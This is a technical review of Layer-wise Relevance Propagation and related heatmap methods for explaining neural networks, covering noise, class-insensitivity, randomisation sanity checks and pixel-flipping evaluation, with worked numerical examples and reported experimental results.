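In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives the same heatmap as gradient × input, so it is equally noisy. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) states that LRP avoids shattered gradients because it does not rely on gradients, but this cannot be true of LRP-0. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) more precisely describes LRP-γ as typically noisy at γ = 0, where the rule is LRP-0, and as more robust for larger γ.

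Nyiri and Gibaru saw this noise when they tested LRP-0 on digits with uneven grey backgrounds. Their network classified 91% of the validation images correctly, but the pixels that LRP-0 ranked highest represented the digits poorly. They also found LRP-0's results on VGG-16 disappointing.

The other rules differ from LRP-0 when a neuron is about to switch off. As its activation approaches zero, so does its relevance. Under LRP-α1β0, no share exceeds 1, so the messages also shrink to zero. Under LRP-0, the shares grow as fast as the relevance shrinks, so the messages keep their size until the neuron switches off and then vanish abruptly. LRP-ε prevents this because ε eventually outweighs the small denominator. According to *Robust Explainability* (2021), a large ε lets only the most salient factors through, which makes the heatmap sparser and less noisy.

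### An example: the larger of two inputs

Montavon and colleagues illustrated these jumps in 2017 with a small network that outputs the larger of two non-negative inputs:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), f = 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 0.5h₃

For the input (3, 2.9), the hidden activations are 0.1, 0 and 5.9, and the score is 3. LRP-α1β0 assigns a relevance of 0.05 to h₁ and 2.95 to h₃. h₁ passes all of its relevance to x₁, while h₃ passes 1.5 to x₁ and 1.45 to x₂. The input relevances are therefore 1.55 for x₁ and 1.45 for x₂.

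LRP-0 assigns the same relevances to the hidden neurons. But x₁ and x₂ contribute 3 and −2.9 to h₁, which sum to only 0.1, so their shares of its relevance are 30 and −29, and the messages they receive from it are 1.5 and −1.45. Adding the messages from h₃ gives 3 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. If x₂ rises to 2.99, the relevance of h₁ falls to 0.005, but its message to x₁ is still 1.5. Once x₂ exceeds x₁, this message disappears and h₂ becomes active instead.

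| Method | Scores at (3, 2.9) | Scores at (2.9, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis (squared) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Gradient × input and LRP-0 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 1.55, 1.45 | 1.45, 1.55 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 1.6, 1.4 | 1.4, 1.6 |

The last row includes the usual correction for neurons that have only positive contributions.

To measure such jumps, Montavon and colleagues divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input and look for the largest value over all pairs of inputs:

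max ‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

The two inputs in the table are about 0.14 apart. The ratio is about 42 for gradient × input and 1.4 for LRP-α1β0. As the inputs move closer together on opposite sides of the line x₁ = x₂, the ratio grows without limit for gradient × input but stays at 1.4 for LRP-α1β0. Sarpong and Commey list a finite limit on this kind of ratio, called Lipschitz stability, as a desirable property and note that plain gradients lack it in practice.

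Montavon and colleagues also moved a handwritten 2 slowly from left to right and added up the relevance in each quarter of the image. The scores from sensitivity analysis fluctuated strongly, while those from LRP-α2β1 changed smoothly. This is a single demonstration, and it does not include gradient × input.

In the example with two inputs, the Shapley values give the smooth answer some independent support, since LRP-α1β0 matches them exactly if zero means "absent". Adding x₁ before x₂ raises the maximum by 3 and adding it after x₂ raises it by 0.1, so the Shapley value of x₁ is the average, 1.55. But this agreement depends on how the network computes the maximum, as LRP-α1β0 scores do in general. If the network computes it as max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂, LRP-α1β0 assigns 0.1 to x₁ and 2.9 to x₂ at (3, 2.9), and 0 and 3 at (2.9, 3). These scores change just as smoothly, but they give x₂ nearly all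 the credit even when x₁ is larger.

### File size and entropy

In their 2015 study, Samek and colleagues used complexity as a secondary measure of heatmap quality. They reasoned that a good heatmap highlights only the relevant regions, so it should compress better than a noisy one. They computed heatmaps for 5,040 images from each of three datasets: ILSVRC2012, which is part of ImageNet, and the scene collections SUN397 and MIT Places. For sensitivity analysis and deconvolution, they merged the colour channels with the Euclidean norm, and for LRP they used the α2β1 setting. The table gives the average file sizes in kilobytes.

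| Dataset and format | Sensitivity analysis | Deconvolution | LRP-α2β1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILSVRC2012, PNG | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| SUN397, PNG | 183 | 166 | 154 |
| MIT Places, PNG | 183 | 167 | 155 |
| ILSVRC2012, JPEG | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| SUN397, JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| MIT Places, JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |

On ILSVRC2012, the PNG files for LRP were on average 13% smaller than those for sensitivity analysis and 6% smaller than those for deconvolution. The JPEG files were 41% and 28% smaller. The PNG result held for almost every image. Entropy, which measures how widely the brightness values in an image are spread, was also lowest for LRP. The study's removal tests ranked the three methods in the same order.

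The result is consistent, but complexity is only a rough measure of noise. A blank heatmap would have the smallest file, and shuffling a heatmap's pixels doesn't change its entropy. File size also depends on how a program turns scores into colours. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels with extreme gradients can leave the rest of a heatmap almost black, and such an image would compress well.

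The comparison also omits gradient × input, so it cannot show how much of the difference comes from LRP's rules. Smilkov and colleagues note that multiplying gradients by the input tends to produce simpler and sharper pictures, perhaps because the image itself has sharp edges. LRP also uses the input values, so it may benefit in the same way.

### Bounds on the scores

In 2025, Binder and colleagues proved that the scores from LRP-αβ have limits that do not depend on the size of the network's weights. They start with a relevance of 1 at the output, so that all scores are fractions of the class score. In the layer t steps below the output, the positive and negative relevances satisfy

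sum of positive relevances ≤ 2ᵗ⁻¹(1 + β)ᵗ

sum of negative relevances ≥ −2ᵗ⁻¹β(1 + β)ᵗ⁻¹

If β = 0, there is no negative relevance, and the total stays between 0 and 1 at any depth. If β is above 0, both bounds grow exponentially with depth.

The proof bounds the relevance one layer at a time, working down through the network. Let P be the sum of the positive relevances in a layer and N the size of the sum of the negative ones. At each neuron, the positive shares add up to 1 + β and the negative shares to −β, whatever the weights are. The message a neuron sends down is positive when its relevance and the share have the same sign, so the positive relevance in the next layer down adds up to at most (1 + β)P + βN. By the same reasoning, the negative relevance has a size of at most βP + (1 + β)N. Messages of opposite sign may cancel, but this only makes the sums smaller.

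For LRP-α2β1, P and N start at 1 and 0 and can reach 2 and 1 after one layer and 5 and 4 after two. The two-input network with f = 2h₁ − h₂ reaches the two-layer values. Its score is 5 and its input relevances are 25 and −20, which are 5 and −4 times the score. The negative relevance exactly meets the two-layer bound of −4. The bound for positive relevance is 8, which is higher than necessary because Binder and colleagues rounded up to simplify the formula. Even without rounding, the absolute relevances can triple with each layer, so after ten layers they could total about 59,000 times the score. Large networks stay far below this because many messages cancel, as in the MNIST network with only 5% negative relevance.

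The corresponding bound for gradients is a product of the norms of the weight matrices, so large weights can make it very large. The bound for LRP-γ does not contain the weights, but it applies only if γ is large enough that, at every neuron with positive contributions, the negative ones add up in magnitude to less than √γ times the positive ones.

These bounds limit how much relevance there is, but not where it goes. Even under LRP-α1β0, a small change to the image could move all of the relevance from one pixel to another. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) searched for such changes in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. By altering images almost invisibly, they could make the heatmap show whatever they wanted while keeping the network's output nearly constant. In one case, the heatmap showed a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated. The methods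 they attacked included LRP with a rule that uses only positive contributions. Bounded scores therefore do not protect against an attacker, even if they reduce ordinary noise.

### How quickly average heatmaps settle

Binder and colleagues used their bounds to study averages of heatmaps over many altered copies of an image. By a standard inequality, the number of copies needed to guarantee that an average has a given accuracy grows with the square of the range of possible scores. For a network with two layers, their formula gives a range of 1 for LRP-α1β0 and 12 for LRP-α2β1, so LRP-α2β1 needs 144 times as many copies for the same guarantee.

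This is a worst case, so they also ran a test on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They made copies of each image, altered with random noise or random changes in brightness, contrast and colour. For each method, they averaged the heatmaps of 25, 50 or 100 copies, did the same with a separate set, and measured the distance between the two averages. A large distance means the averaged heatmap still depends heavily on which copies were used.

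Without rescaling, the distances for sensitivity analysis with squared derivatives were 447 to 78,109 times as large as for LRP-α1β0. These ratios are weak evidence about noise because gradients and relevances have different units. Dividing every gradient by 1,000 would reduce the distance by the same factor without changing how the heatmap looks. Binder and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison after scaling each average heatmap to length 1. The table shows how many times as large the distance was for sensitivity analysis as for each LRP rule. The ranges cover both kinds of alteration and all three numbers of copies.

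| Network | Compared with LRP-α1β0 | Compared with LRP-α2β1 | Compared with LRP-γ (γ = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 2.8–4.9 | 1.1–1.9 | 2.8–4.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.1–3.1 | 0.9–1.3 | 2.1–2.9 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 3.3–5.1 | 1.5–2.2 | 0.3–0.4 |

LRP-α1β0 was more stable than sensitivity analysis in every case. If the distance shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, a ratio of 2 means sensitivity analysis needs four times as many copies for the same accuracy. LRP-α2β1 had a much smaller advantage, and on ResNet-50 it was sometimes slightly less stable than sensitivity analysis. The ratios relative to gradient × input were 2.3 to 8.7 for LRP-α1β0 and 0.9 to 3.5 for LRP-α2β1.

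Including more negative evidence therefore makes heatmaps noisier. LRP-α1β0 gives the steadiest heatmaps because it leaves out negative contributions, and LRP-α2β1 loses most of that advantage by including them. The claims that LRP shows negative evidence and that its heatmaps are less noisy are each true of some rules, but the rule with the least noise shows no negative evidence.

LRP-γ did about as well as LRP-α1β0 on the two convolutional networks, but on Swin-V2-Tiny, a transformer, its distances were two to three times as large as those for sensitivity analysis. Binder and colleagues did not check whether γ was large enough for their bound to apply. They tested γ values of 100 and 1,000, far above the 0.25 in Montavon's code for VGG-16, so the experiment does not show how noisy LRP-γ is at the settings people normally use.

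### Averaging as another remedy

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) divides the remedies for noisy gradients into two groups: changing the backward pass, as LRP does, and averaging over noise. SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, belongs to the second group. It adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient heatmap M for each copy, and takes the average:

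M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

In the example with two inputs, the gradient at (3, 2.9) is (1, 0). Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input makes x₂ the larger input in about 24% of the copies, so the average gradient is about (0.76, 0.24). At (2.9, 3) it is about (0.24, 0.76), so the average gradient changes much less between the two points than the plain gradient does. With less noise, the average moves back towards the plain gradient, as *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves in general.

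The noise level also determines how much detail remains. For the ripple 0.01 · sin(1000x), noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 reduces the largest slope from 10 to about 6, and a standard deviation of 0.01 reduces it almost to zero. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* describes the combination of gradient and averaging as a band-pass filter, because the gradient suppresses slow changes in the function and the averaging suppresses fast ones.

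Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies brought little further improvement. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged by eye that the SmoothGrad heatmaps were consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients. They suggest that the added noise might improve the heatmaps for reasons other than smoothing the gradient. *AdaptGrad* points to a source of noise in SmoothGrad itself.

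*AdaptGrad* (2024) shows that some noised copies fall outside the valid range of pixel values. For a pure white pixel, for example, half the copies are brighter than white. In one experiment, this accounted for up to 12.6% of the noise measure.

Averaging also takes much more computation, since 50 copies need 50 forward and 50 backward passes, while LRP-α1β0 takes about as much as three forward passes. But the two remedies can be combined, and Binder and colleagues cite earlier work that averages LRP heatmaps in the same way as SmoothGrad. *NoiseGrad* (2021), whose experiments include LRP-γ, adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image. On 200 test images, heatmaps made with noise in the weights ranked pixels about as well as those made with noise in the image, and using both kinds of noise improved the ranking further.

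Montavon and colleagues shift the image by a few pixels in different directions, compute a heatmap for each shift, move each heatmap back, and average them. Unlike blurring, this keeps the heatmap's full resolution. On a fully connected MNIST network with noisy LRP-α2β1 heatmaps, averaging over all 25 shifts of up to two pixels in each direction made the heatmaps much cleaner. Larger shifts removed more noise but also changed how much evidence each image received, and the heatmap of one 8 became noticeably weaker. Shifts that are too large can also produce images unlike any the network has learned to classify, so its predictions and their heatmaps may become erratic.

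## Whether the heatmaps still depend on the class and the weights

A heatmap can be clean because it has lost information about the prediction. An edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness, draws a tidy outline of a zebra without using a neural network. The heatmap for the "zebra" score should differ from the one for the "elephant" score, and it should change if random numbers replace the network's learned weights. LRP-α1β0, the rule with the steadiest heatmaps, often fails both tests.

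### How averaging removes the class

Under LRP-α1β0, the shares at each neuron are never negative and add up to one. Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 0.6 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.4 to the second, and the second neuron does the reverse. Each layer's matrix then has the rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). One class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and another class starts with all of it on the second.

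| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the classes to a fifth of its previous size. After ten layers, about a ten-millionth of it remains.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) proved that the same thing happens to long products of non-negative matrices in general. Such a product approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns all point in the same direction, so multiplying it by any starting vector gives the same pattern times a single number. Programs usually rescale a heatmap before displaying it, which removes the size of this number but not its sign, and a negative sign reverses the colours. The output layer separates the classes, but it comes first in the backward pass, so its information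 goes through the most averaging.

The theorem excludes sequences whose limit has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles, as when two neurons share no input that contributes positively to both. If each neuron in the example passed all its relevance to its own partner below, the relevance would not mix and the classes would remain distinguishable. Fully connected layers meet the theorem's conditions. Convolutional layers mix only neighbouring positions, so the pattern within one small region converges sooner than the distribution of relevance over the whole image. The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, but when Sixt and colleagues simulated products of random positive matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, these converged to within rounding error after seven steps.

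The argument does not apply to LRP-0 or gradient × input, because their shares can be negative and large, and products of gradient matrices do not converge in this way. The averaging that makes LRP-α1β0 less noisy than LRP-0 also evens out differences between paths through the network, including some that distinguish one class from another.

### Measurements on image classifiers

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on VGG-16, ResNet-50 (a residual network) and a small six-layer network, using 200 validation images. In one test, they made heatmaps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class, then compared them using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods predicted to converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one example with LRP-α1β0 on VGG-16, they scaled the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King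 Charles spaniel" to the same range, and the absolute differences between them added up to only 0.00037.

A second test left the classes out altogether. They placed two unrelated sets of random relevances at an upper layer, propagated both downwards, and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They tried three settings of LRP-αβ:

- LRP-α1β0 converged fastest. On the six-layer network, the median similarity was within a millionth of 1.
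- LRP-α2β1 also converged on the large networks, to a similarity of at least 0.99.
- LRP-α5β4 converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and its heatmaps were noisier.

The result for LRP-α2β1 matters because the theorem does not cover it. Including some negative relevance is evidently not enough to preserve information about the class, at least when the positive part has twice the weight. For convolutional layers, however, the test compares the relevances at each position separately. A similarity of 1 means that the pattern at every position is fixed, but the amount of relevance at one position can still vary relative to another.

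DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, did not converge. It did converge when Sixt and colleagues kept the two apart. This is good evidence that the loss comes from how the rules treat signs and not from some other feature of the networks.

They also suggest that few people had noticed because most images in the standard datasets show one kind of object, so a heatmap that always outlines the main object looks right. The loss may also do little harm in some uses. In brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, for example, local features can be enough to indicate the disease, and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

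### Subtracting the other classes

Gu and colleagues had reported the problem in 2018. They applied LRP-α1β0 to AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, with the pixel-range rule at the input, and produced heatmaps for each network's three most probable classes and for a random group of ten classes. The heatmaps for an image were almost identical whichever classes they explained. In photographs of zebras with elephants, the heatmap for either animal highlighted both.

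They attributed this to the ReLUs and max-pooling layers, which determine the neurons that can receive relevance, regardless of the class being explained. The rank-one argument explains the difference between the two rules better, because LRP-0 has the same restriction and its heatmaps do change with the class.

Their remedy, contrastive LRP (CLRP), computes a second heatmap for everything except the chosen class and subtracts it from the first:

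R_CLRP = max(0, R − R_other)

One version of CLRP builds the heatmap to be subtracted by giving the other classes equal parts of the chosen class's score and propagating these. Another reverses the signs of the last layer's weights. This heatmap and the chosen class's heatmap start with the same total relevance, so subtracting cancels what they share. If the heatmap for "zebra" is (5, 3, 2) and the one for the other classes is (2, 3, 5), the difference is (3, 0, −3). CLRP then sets negative values to zero, which leaves (3, 0, 0). This last step deletes evidence against the class, which LRP was supposed to make visible.

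CLRP separated the zebras from the elephants. In 50,000 ImageNet validation images, it also placed relevance inside the labelled object's bounding box more accurately than LRP did. A third experiment masked the 9 × 9 pixels around the most relevant point and measured how far the activation for the correct class fell.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
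| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| CLRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

CLRP improved on LRP by 25% to 29% on AlexNet but by only 4% to 5% on VGG-16. Guided backpropagation did best on VGG-16, although its heatmaps barely depend on the class. The test uses the correct class, which is usually that of the most prominent object, so a method can do well by finding that object every time.

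Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, avoided this weakness by also explaining the second most probable class. When they covered the point that plain LRP ranked highest for that second class, its probability rose, probably because the point lay on the main object, which belonged to a different class. This is some of the clearest evidence that class-insensitivity makes an explanation wrong, not just vague.

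Their own method changes how much relevance each rival class receives at the start. CLRP penalises all rivals equally, so with 1,000 classes an elephant standing next to the zebra counts no more than a teapot that is not in the picture. Softmax-gradient LRP uses the derivatives of the chosen class's probability p_t with respect to the class scores:

- the chosen class starts with p_t(1 − p_t)
- every other class n starts with −p_t p_n

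If the probabilities are 0.6 for "zebra", 0.3 for "elephant" and 0.1 for a third class, the starting relevances are 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06, which add up to zero. "Elephant" accounts for three quarters of the negative relevance, compared with half under CLRP.

On VGG-16, covering the top-ranked patch lowered the probability of the correct class more with this method than with LRP or CLRP, for all five patch sizes from 1 to 9 pixels. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by a coarse, class-specific map from the last convolutional layer, was slightly better for the correct class when the patches were at least 5 pixels wide. For the second most probable class, the method also beat Guided Grad-CAM. Iwana and colleagues also show that the method did poorly when the object filled the whole image, and when it was a minor part of the scene, such as chocolate sauce, because the relevance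 subtracted for other objects overwhelmed it.

Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction doesn't remove the convergence. In the two-neuron example, subtracting the second class from the first after three layers leaves (0.008, −0.008). This points to the correct neuron, so contrast can recover information that is hard to see in the separate heatmaps. But the remainder is less than 1% of the original relevance, and rescaling makes it look as strong as any other heatmap. With more layers, rounding errors could eventually replace the remainder.

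*Relative Attributing Propagation* (Nam, Gur and colleagues, 2019) addresses a different fault. It reports that LRP-α2β1 gives the same parts of an object both high positive and high negative relevance, which mostly cancel and leave positive and negative pixels side by side. Its method first divides the score among neurons in proportion to the size of their contributions, ignoring the sign. If three neurons contribute 6, −3 and 1 to a score of 4, they receive 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4. In the layers below, the method passes relevance to inputs with positive and negative contributions alike. This assigns too much relevance in total, so the method subtracts the excess evenly from all active neurons, which gives those with little influence negative relevance.

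Negative relevance therefore means "unimportant" here rather than "against the class", and the neuron that lowered the score by 3 has positive relevance. Nam and colleagues report clear improvements over earlier methods in how well the heatmaps match object outlines, how much relevance falls outside the objects, and how the prediction changes when they disturb parts of the image. A method can do well on the first two measures by separating an object from its background, even if it doesn't distinguish between classes.

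### Contrast in language models

Researchers have since applied contrastive explanation to language models, where the classes are tokens, the words or word fragments that a model can produce next. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to study mistakes. They took the first wrong token in an answer and a better alternative, and explained the difference between the two tokens' scores with AttnLRP, a variant of LRP for transformers. If a word in the prompt adds 2 to the wrong token's score and 5 to the better one's, its relevance is −3, whereas explaining the wrong token alone would give 2. The subtraction happens at the output, so one backward pass is enough.

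The mistakes came from small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction-following, mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools. Tan and colleagues required that substituting the alternative token put the model back on a correct path, and that the scores differ by more than 1. Only about a fifth of the 926 failures met both conditions, ranging from 17% on the long tasks to 41% in mathematics. Even among these, only some of the explanations were informative. Contrasting two tokens makes the question more precise, but many failures can't be reduced to a choice between two tokens.

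### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues popularized another kind of test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. The networks included Inception v3, a large image classifier, and smaller networks for classifying images of digits and clothing. Gradient heatmaps changed, but guided backpropagation heatmaps stayed almost the same.

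Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient × input, which stands in for LRP-0, rather than an LRP rule itself. The result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. With signed scores, the rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after randomization fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, the heatmaps stayed similar, and a bird was still recognizable after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Multiplying by the input explains the similarity, since a digit's zero background stays zero whatever the gradient is. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and again the signs changed while the shape of the input remained.

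Sixt and colleagues applied the randomisation test to LRP-αβ on VGG-16. Heatmaps from the converging rules remained almost identical even after some convolutional layers were randomised. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of LRP-α1β0 heatmaps, so they also compared each original with the inverted version and kept the higher similarity. This is reasonable for measuring whether the pattern survives, but it hides the sign reversals that randomisation did cause.

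*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a milder reading, that such heatmaps show which input information the network uses, not how much each input adds to a score. The heatmaps would then be useful for some purposes, but this reading gives up LRP's original claim to divide a particular score among the pixels.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

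LRP's developers replied that the randomisation tests measure the wrong thing. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that these tests disagree with occlusion tests, which blur the regions a heatmap ranks highest and measure how the prediction changes. On the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images, several LRP variants and guided backpropagation did clearly better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients under occlusion, but worse under randomisation.

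One reason is that the similarity index rewards noise. For two patches A and B, it contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. With variances of 0.04 and C = 0.0009, a covariance of 0.03 gives about 0.75, while unrelated noise, with a covariance of zero, gives about 0.01. A method that produced a new random picture every time would pass with an excellent score. Noisy gradients have part of the same advantage.

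The other reason is that a partly random network still has much in common with the original. If its lower layers don't react to the smooth surface of a lake, no upper layer can make the lake relevant. Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. If two groups of neurons are equally large and one is at least ten times as active as the other, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is about 3% or less, according to the theorem in the paper. In networks with skip connections, information can also bypass the random layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the output of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones, so the LRP heatmap correctly hardly changed. Their 2025 paper adds that LRP-αβ scores have bounds that don't depend on the weights, which helps explain this low sensitivity.

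Test results also depend on the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images that contain several objects, and the task determines which of them is relevant. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation pass here. A method can therefore fail the usual test because the images contain only one object worth highlighting.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check that the weights have some effect. But their reply does not address the evidence from comparing classes, which uses the trained network with its weights intact. Occluding the top-ranked regions is not decisive either, because guided backpropagation also does well at it. Both results could come from a heatmap that highlights the main object regardless of which class it is meant to explain.

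### Using LRP-0 near the output

Using different rules at different depths addresses the loss more directly, because LRP-0 in the fully connected layers preserves differences between classes where the network computes them. Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured the effect on a CaffeNet classifier using PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs that often show several kinds of object. They made a heatmap for each class present in an image and calculated what fraction of the positive relevance fell inside the boxes around that class's objects. They counted objects as small if their boxes covered at most a quarter of the image.

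| Rule | Small objects | All objects |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, then LRP-α2β1, flat rule at the input | 0.307 | 0.532 |
| LRP-0, then LRP-α1β0 | 0.306 | 0.539 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 0.236 | 0.480 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.212 | 0.470 |
| LRP-α2β1 throughout | 0.205 | 0.452 |
| LRP-α1β0 throughout | 0.163 | 0.403 |
| Relevance spread evenly | 0.100 | 0.322 |

Changing only the rule near the output nearly doubled the fraction for small objects, from 0.163 to 0.306. Using LRP-0 in every layer also beat using LRP-α1β0 in every layer, as expected if LRP-α1β0 highlights every object. On ImageNet, where the labels cover one class per image and the network was the deeper VGG-16, LRP-α1β0 instead beat LRP-0 for small objects, with 0.306 against 0.236. Noise lowered the scores there more than class-insensitivity did. The combinations of rules shown in the table still scored higher than both, at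 0.347 to 0.397.

The measure assumes that the networks rely on the objects rather than their surroundings. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this by covering either the object or its surroundings, and covering the object lowered the networks' scores more. Placing more relevance inside the boxes is therefore reasonable evidence of a better explanation, though a correct heatmap would look worse if the network partly used the background.

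Sixt and colleagues found that the combination solves only part of the problem. On VGG-16, random weights did change its heatmaps, but mainly by making whole regions stronger or weaker. The fine detail within a region stayed the same, because convergence began as soon as the backward pass reached the layers that use LRP-αβ. Such a heatmap can show that the network found the zebra on the left and the elephant on the right, but stripes in the heatmap are weak evidence that the network used the zebra's stripes. On ResNet-50, the combination did not prevent convergence even across regions. This network has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers cover a grid of just 7 × 7 positions, so a few of them are enough to mix the whole image.

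The objection therefore applies most strongly to LRP-α1β0 and LRP-α2β1 used throughout a deep network. LRP-0 avoids it but produces noisy heatmaps, and combined rules still highlight class-specific locations on networks like VGG-16. Sixt and colleagues did not test LRP-γ. At the small values of γ common in practice, it keeps some negative contributions, but the theorem does not establish whether these are enough to make the heatmaps depend on the class and the weights.

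## Which method finds the inputs that matter: removal tests

A heatmap that changes with the class can still rank the wrong pixels highest. To check the ranking, researchers remove inputs in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and record how fast the class score falls. The faster it falls, the more selective the heatmap. LRP's developers rely mainly on tests of this kind for their third claim, that LRP is better at picking out the inputs that drive the output.

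### Pixel-flipping and its two scores

Bach and colleagues introduced the test in 2015, and it became known as pixel-flipping. Montavon and colleagues give a version that works for any kind of input:

1. Compute the heatmap once and sort the inputs from most to least relevant.
2. Record the class score f(x).
3. Remove the next input in the order and record the new score.
4. Repeat step 3 for all inputs or for a fixed number of them.
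5. Plot the recorded scores and compute the area under the curve. A lower area is better.

Researchers usually average the results of a removal test over many images. A network needs a value for every input, so "removing" a pixel means replacing it, for example with black, grey, a blur or random noise. Removing a word from text usually means setting the numbers that represent it to zero.

Samek and colleagues extended the test to regions of colour photographs in 2015. They measured the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) instead of the area under it:

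AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾))⟩, with k running from 0 to L

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals, L is the number of removals, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A higher AOPC is better. AOPC equals the original score minus the average recorded score, so it ranks methods in the same order as the area under the curve, as long as both cover the same steps.

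Neither number means much on its own, because the AOPC depends on the network as well as the heatmap. Samek and colleagues also computed the AOPC of one network at different stages of its training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that it correlated with the network's accuracy. A fair comparison of methods therefore has to use the same network and images.

### An example with four features

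Suppose the score is f = 3a + 2b + 0c − 2d and all four features have the value 1. The score is 3, and removing a feature sets its value to 0. Gradient × input and LRP-0 assign the features 3, 2, 0 and −2, so the removal order is a, b, c, d. Squared gradients are 9, 4, 0 and 4, so b and d tie, and the order could be a, d, b, c. A method that replaces negative scores with zero gives 3, 2, 0 and 0, so c and d tie, and it may remove d before c.

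| Scores used for ranking | Removal order | Recorded scores | Average | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | a, b, c, d | 3, 0, −2, −2, 0 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Positive only | a, b, d, c | 3, 0, −2, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Squared gradients | a, d, b, c | 3, 0, 2, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Signed scores do best because they keep d, the feature that opposes the output, until the end. Squared gradients do worst because they remove d early, which raises the score from 0 to 2. They rank b and d equally, so a lucky tie-break could have given a better order, but if d had a weight of −2.1, they would have removed it before b regardless.

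The difference between signed and positive-only scores appears only late in the test. If the test stops after two removals, both give the curve 3, 0, −2, while squared gradients give 3, 0, 2. A short test therefore penalises a method for ranking opposing evidence near the top, but not for failing to distinguish opposing evidence from irrelevant inputs.

### The first experiments

Bach and colleagues used handwritten digits from MNIST, with white pixels set to −1 and black pixels to 1. They flipped a pixel by multiplying it by −1 to swap its colour. For 1,011 threes and 983 fours, the score of the correct class fell sharply when they flipped the pixels with the highest relevance first, but very slowly when they started with the pixels whose relevance was closest to zero. The pattern was the same when they averaged over all ten digits.

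Bach and colleagues also flipped only background pixels with high relevance. The score again fell fast, and the threes turned into eights. This supports the idea that gaps between strokes can be evidence. They used the result to argue against judging a heatmap by how well it outlines the object. They acknowledged that digits favour their method slightly, because a classifier can learn the task well and may use features similar to the ones people use.

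The experiment did not include a rival heatmap method. It used LRP-0, and flipping suits this rule particularly well. As long as the network stays in the same linear region, flipping pixel i changes the score by

−2xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = −2Rᵢ

where Rᵢ is the relevance under LRP-0, apart from the treatment of biases. Gradient × input would therefore have done about as well. Since nearly every pixel is close to −1 or 1, the size of its relevance is also close to the size of its derivative. Sensitivity analysis would have differed from LRP-0 almost only by lacking the sign.

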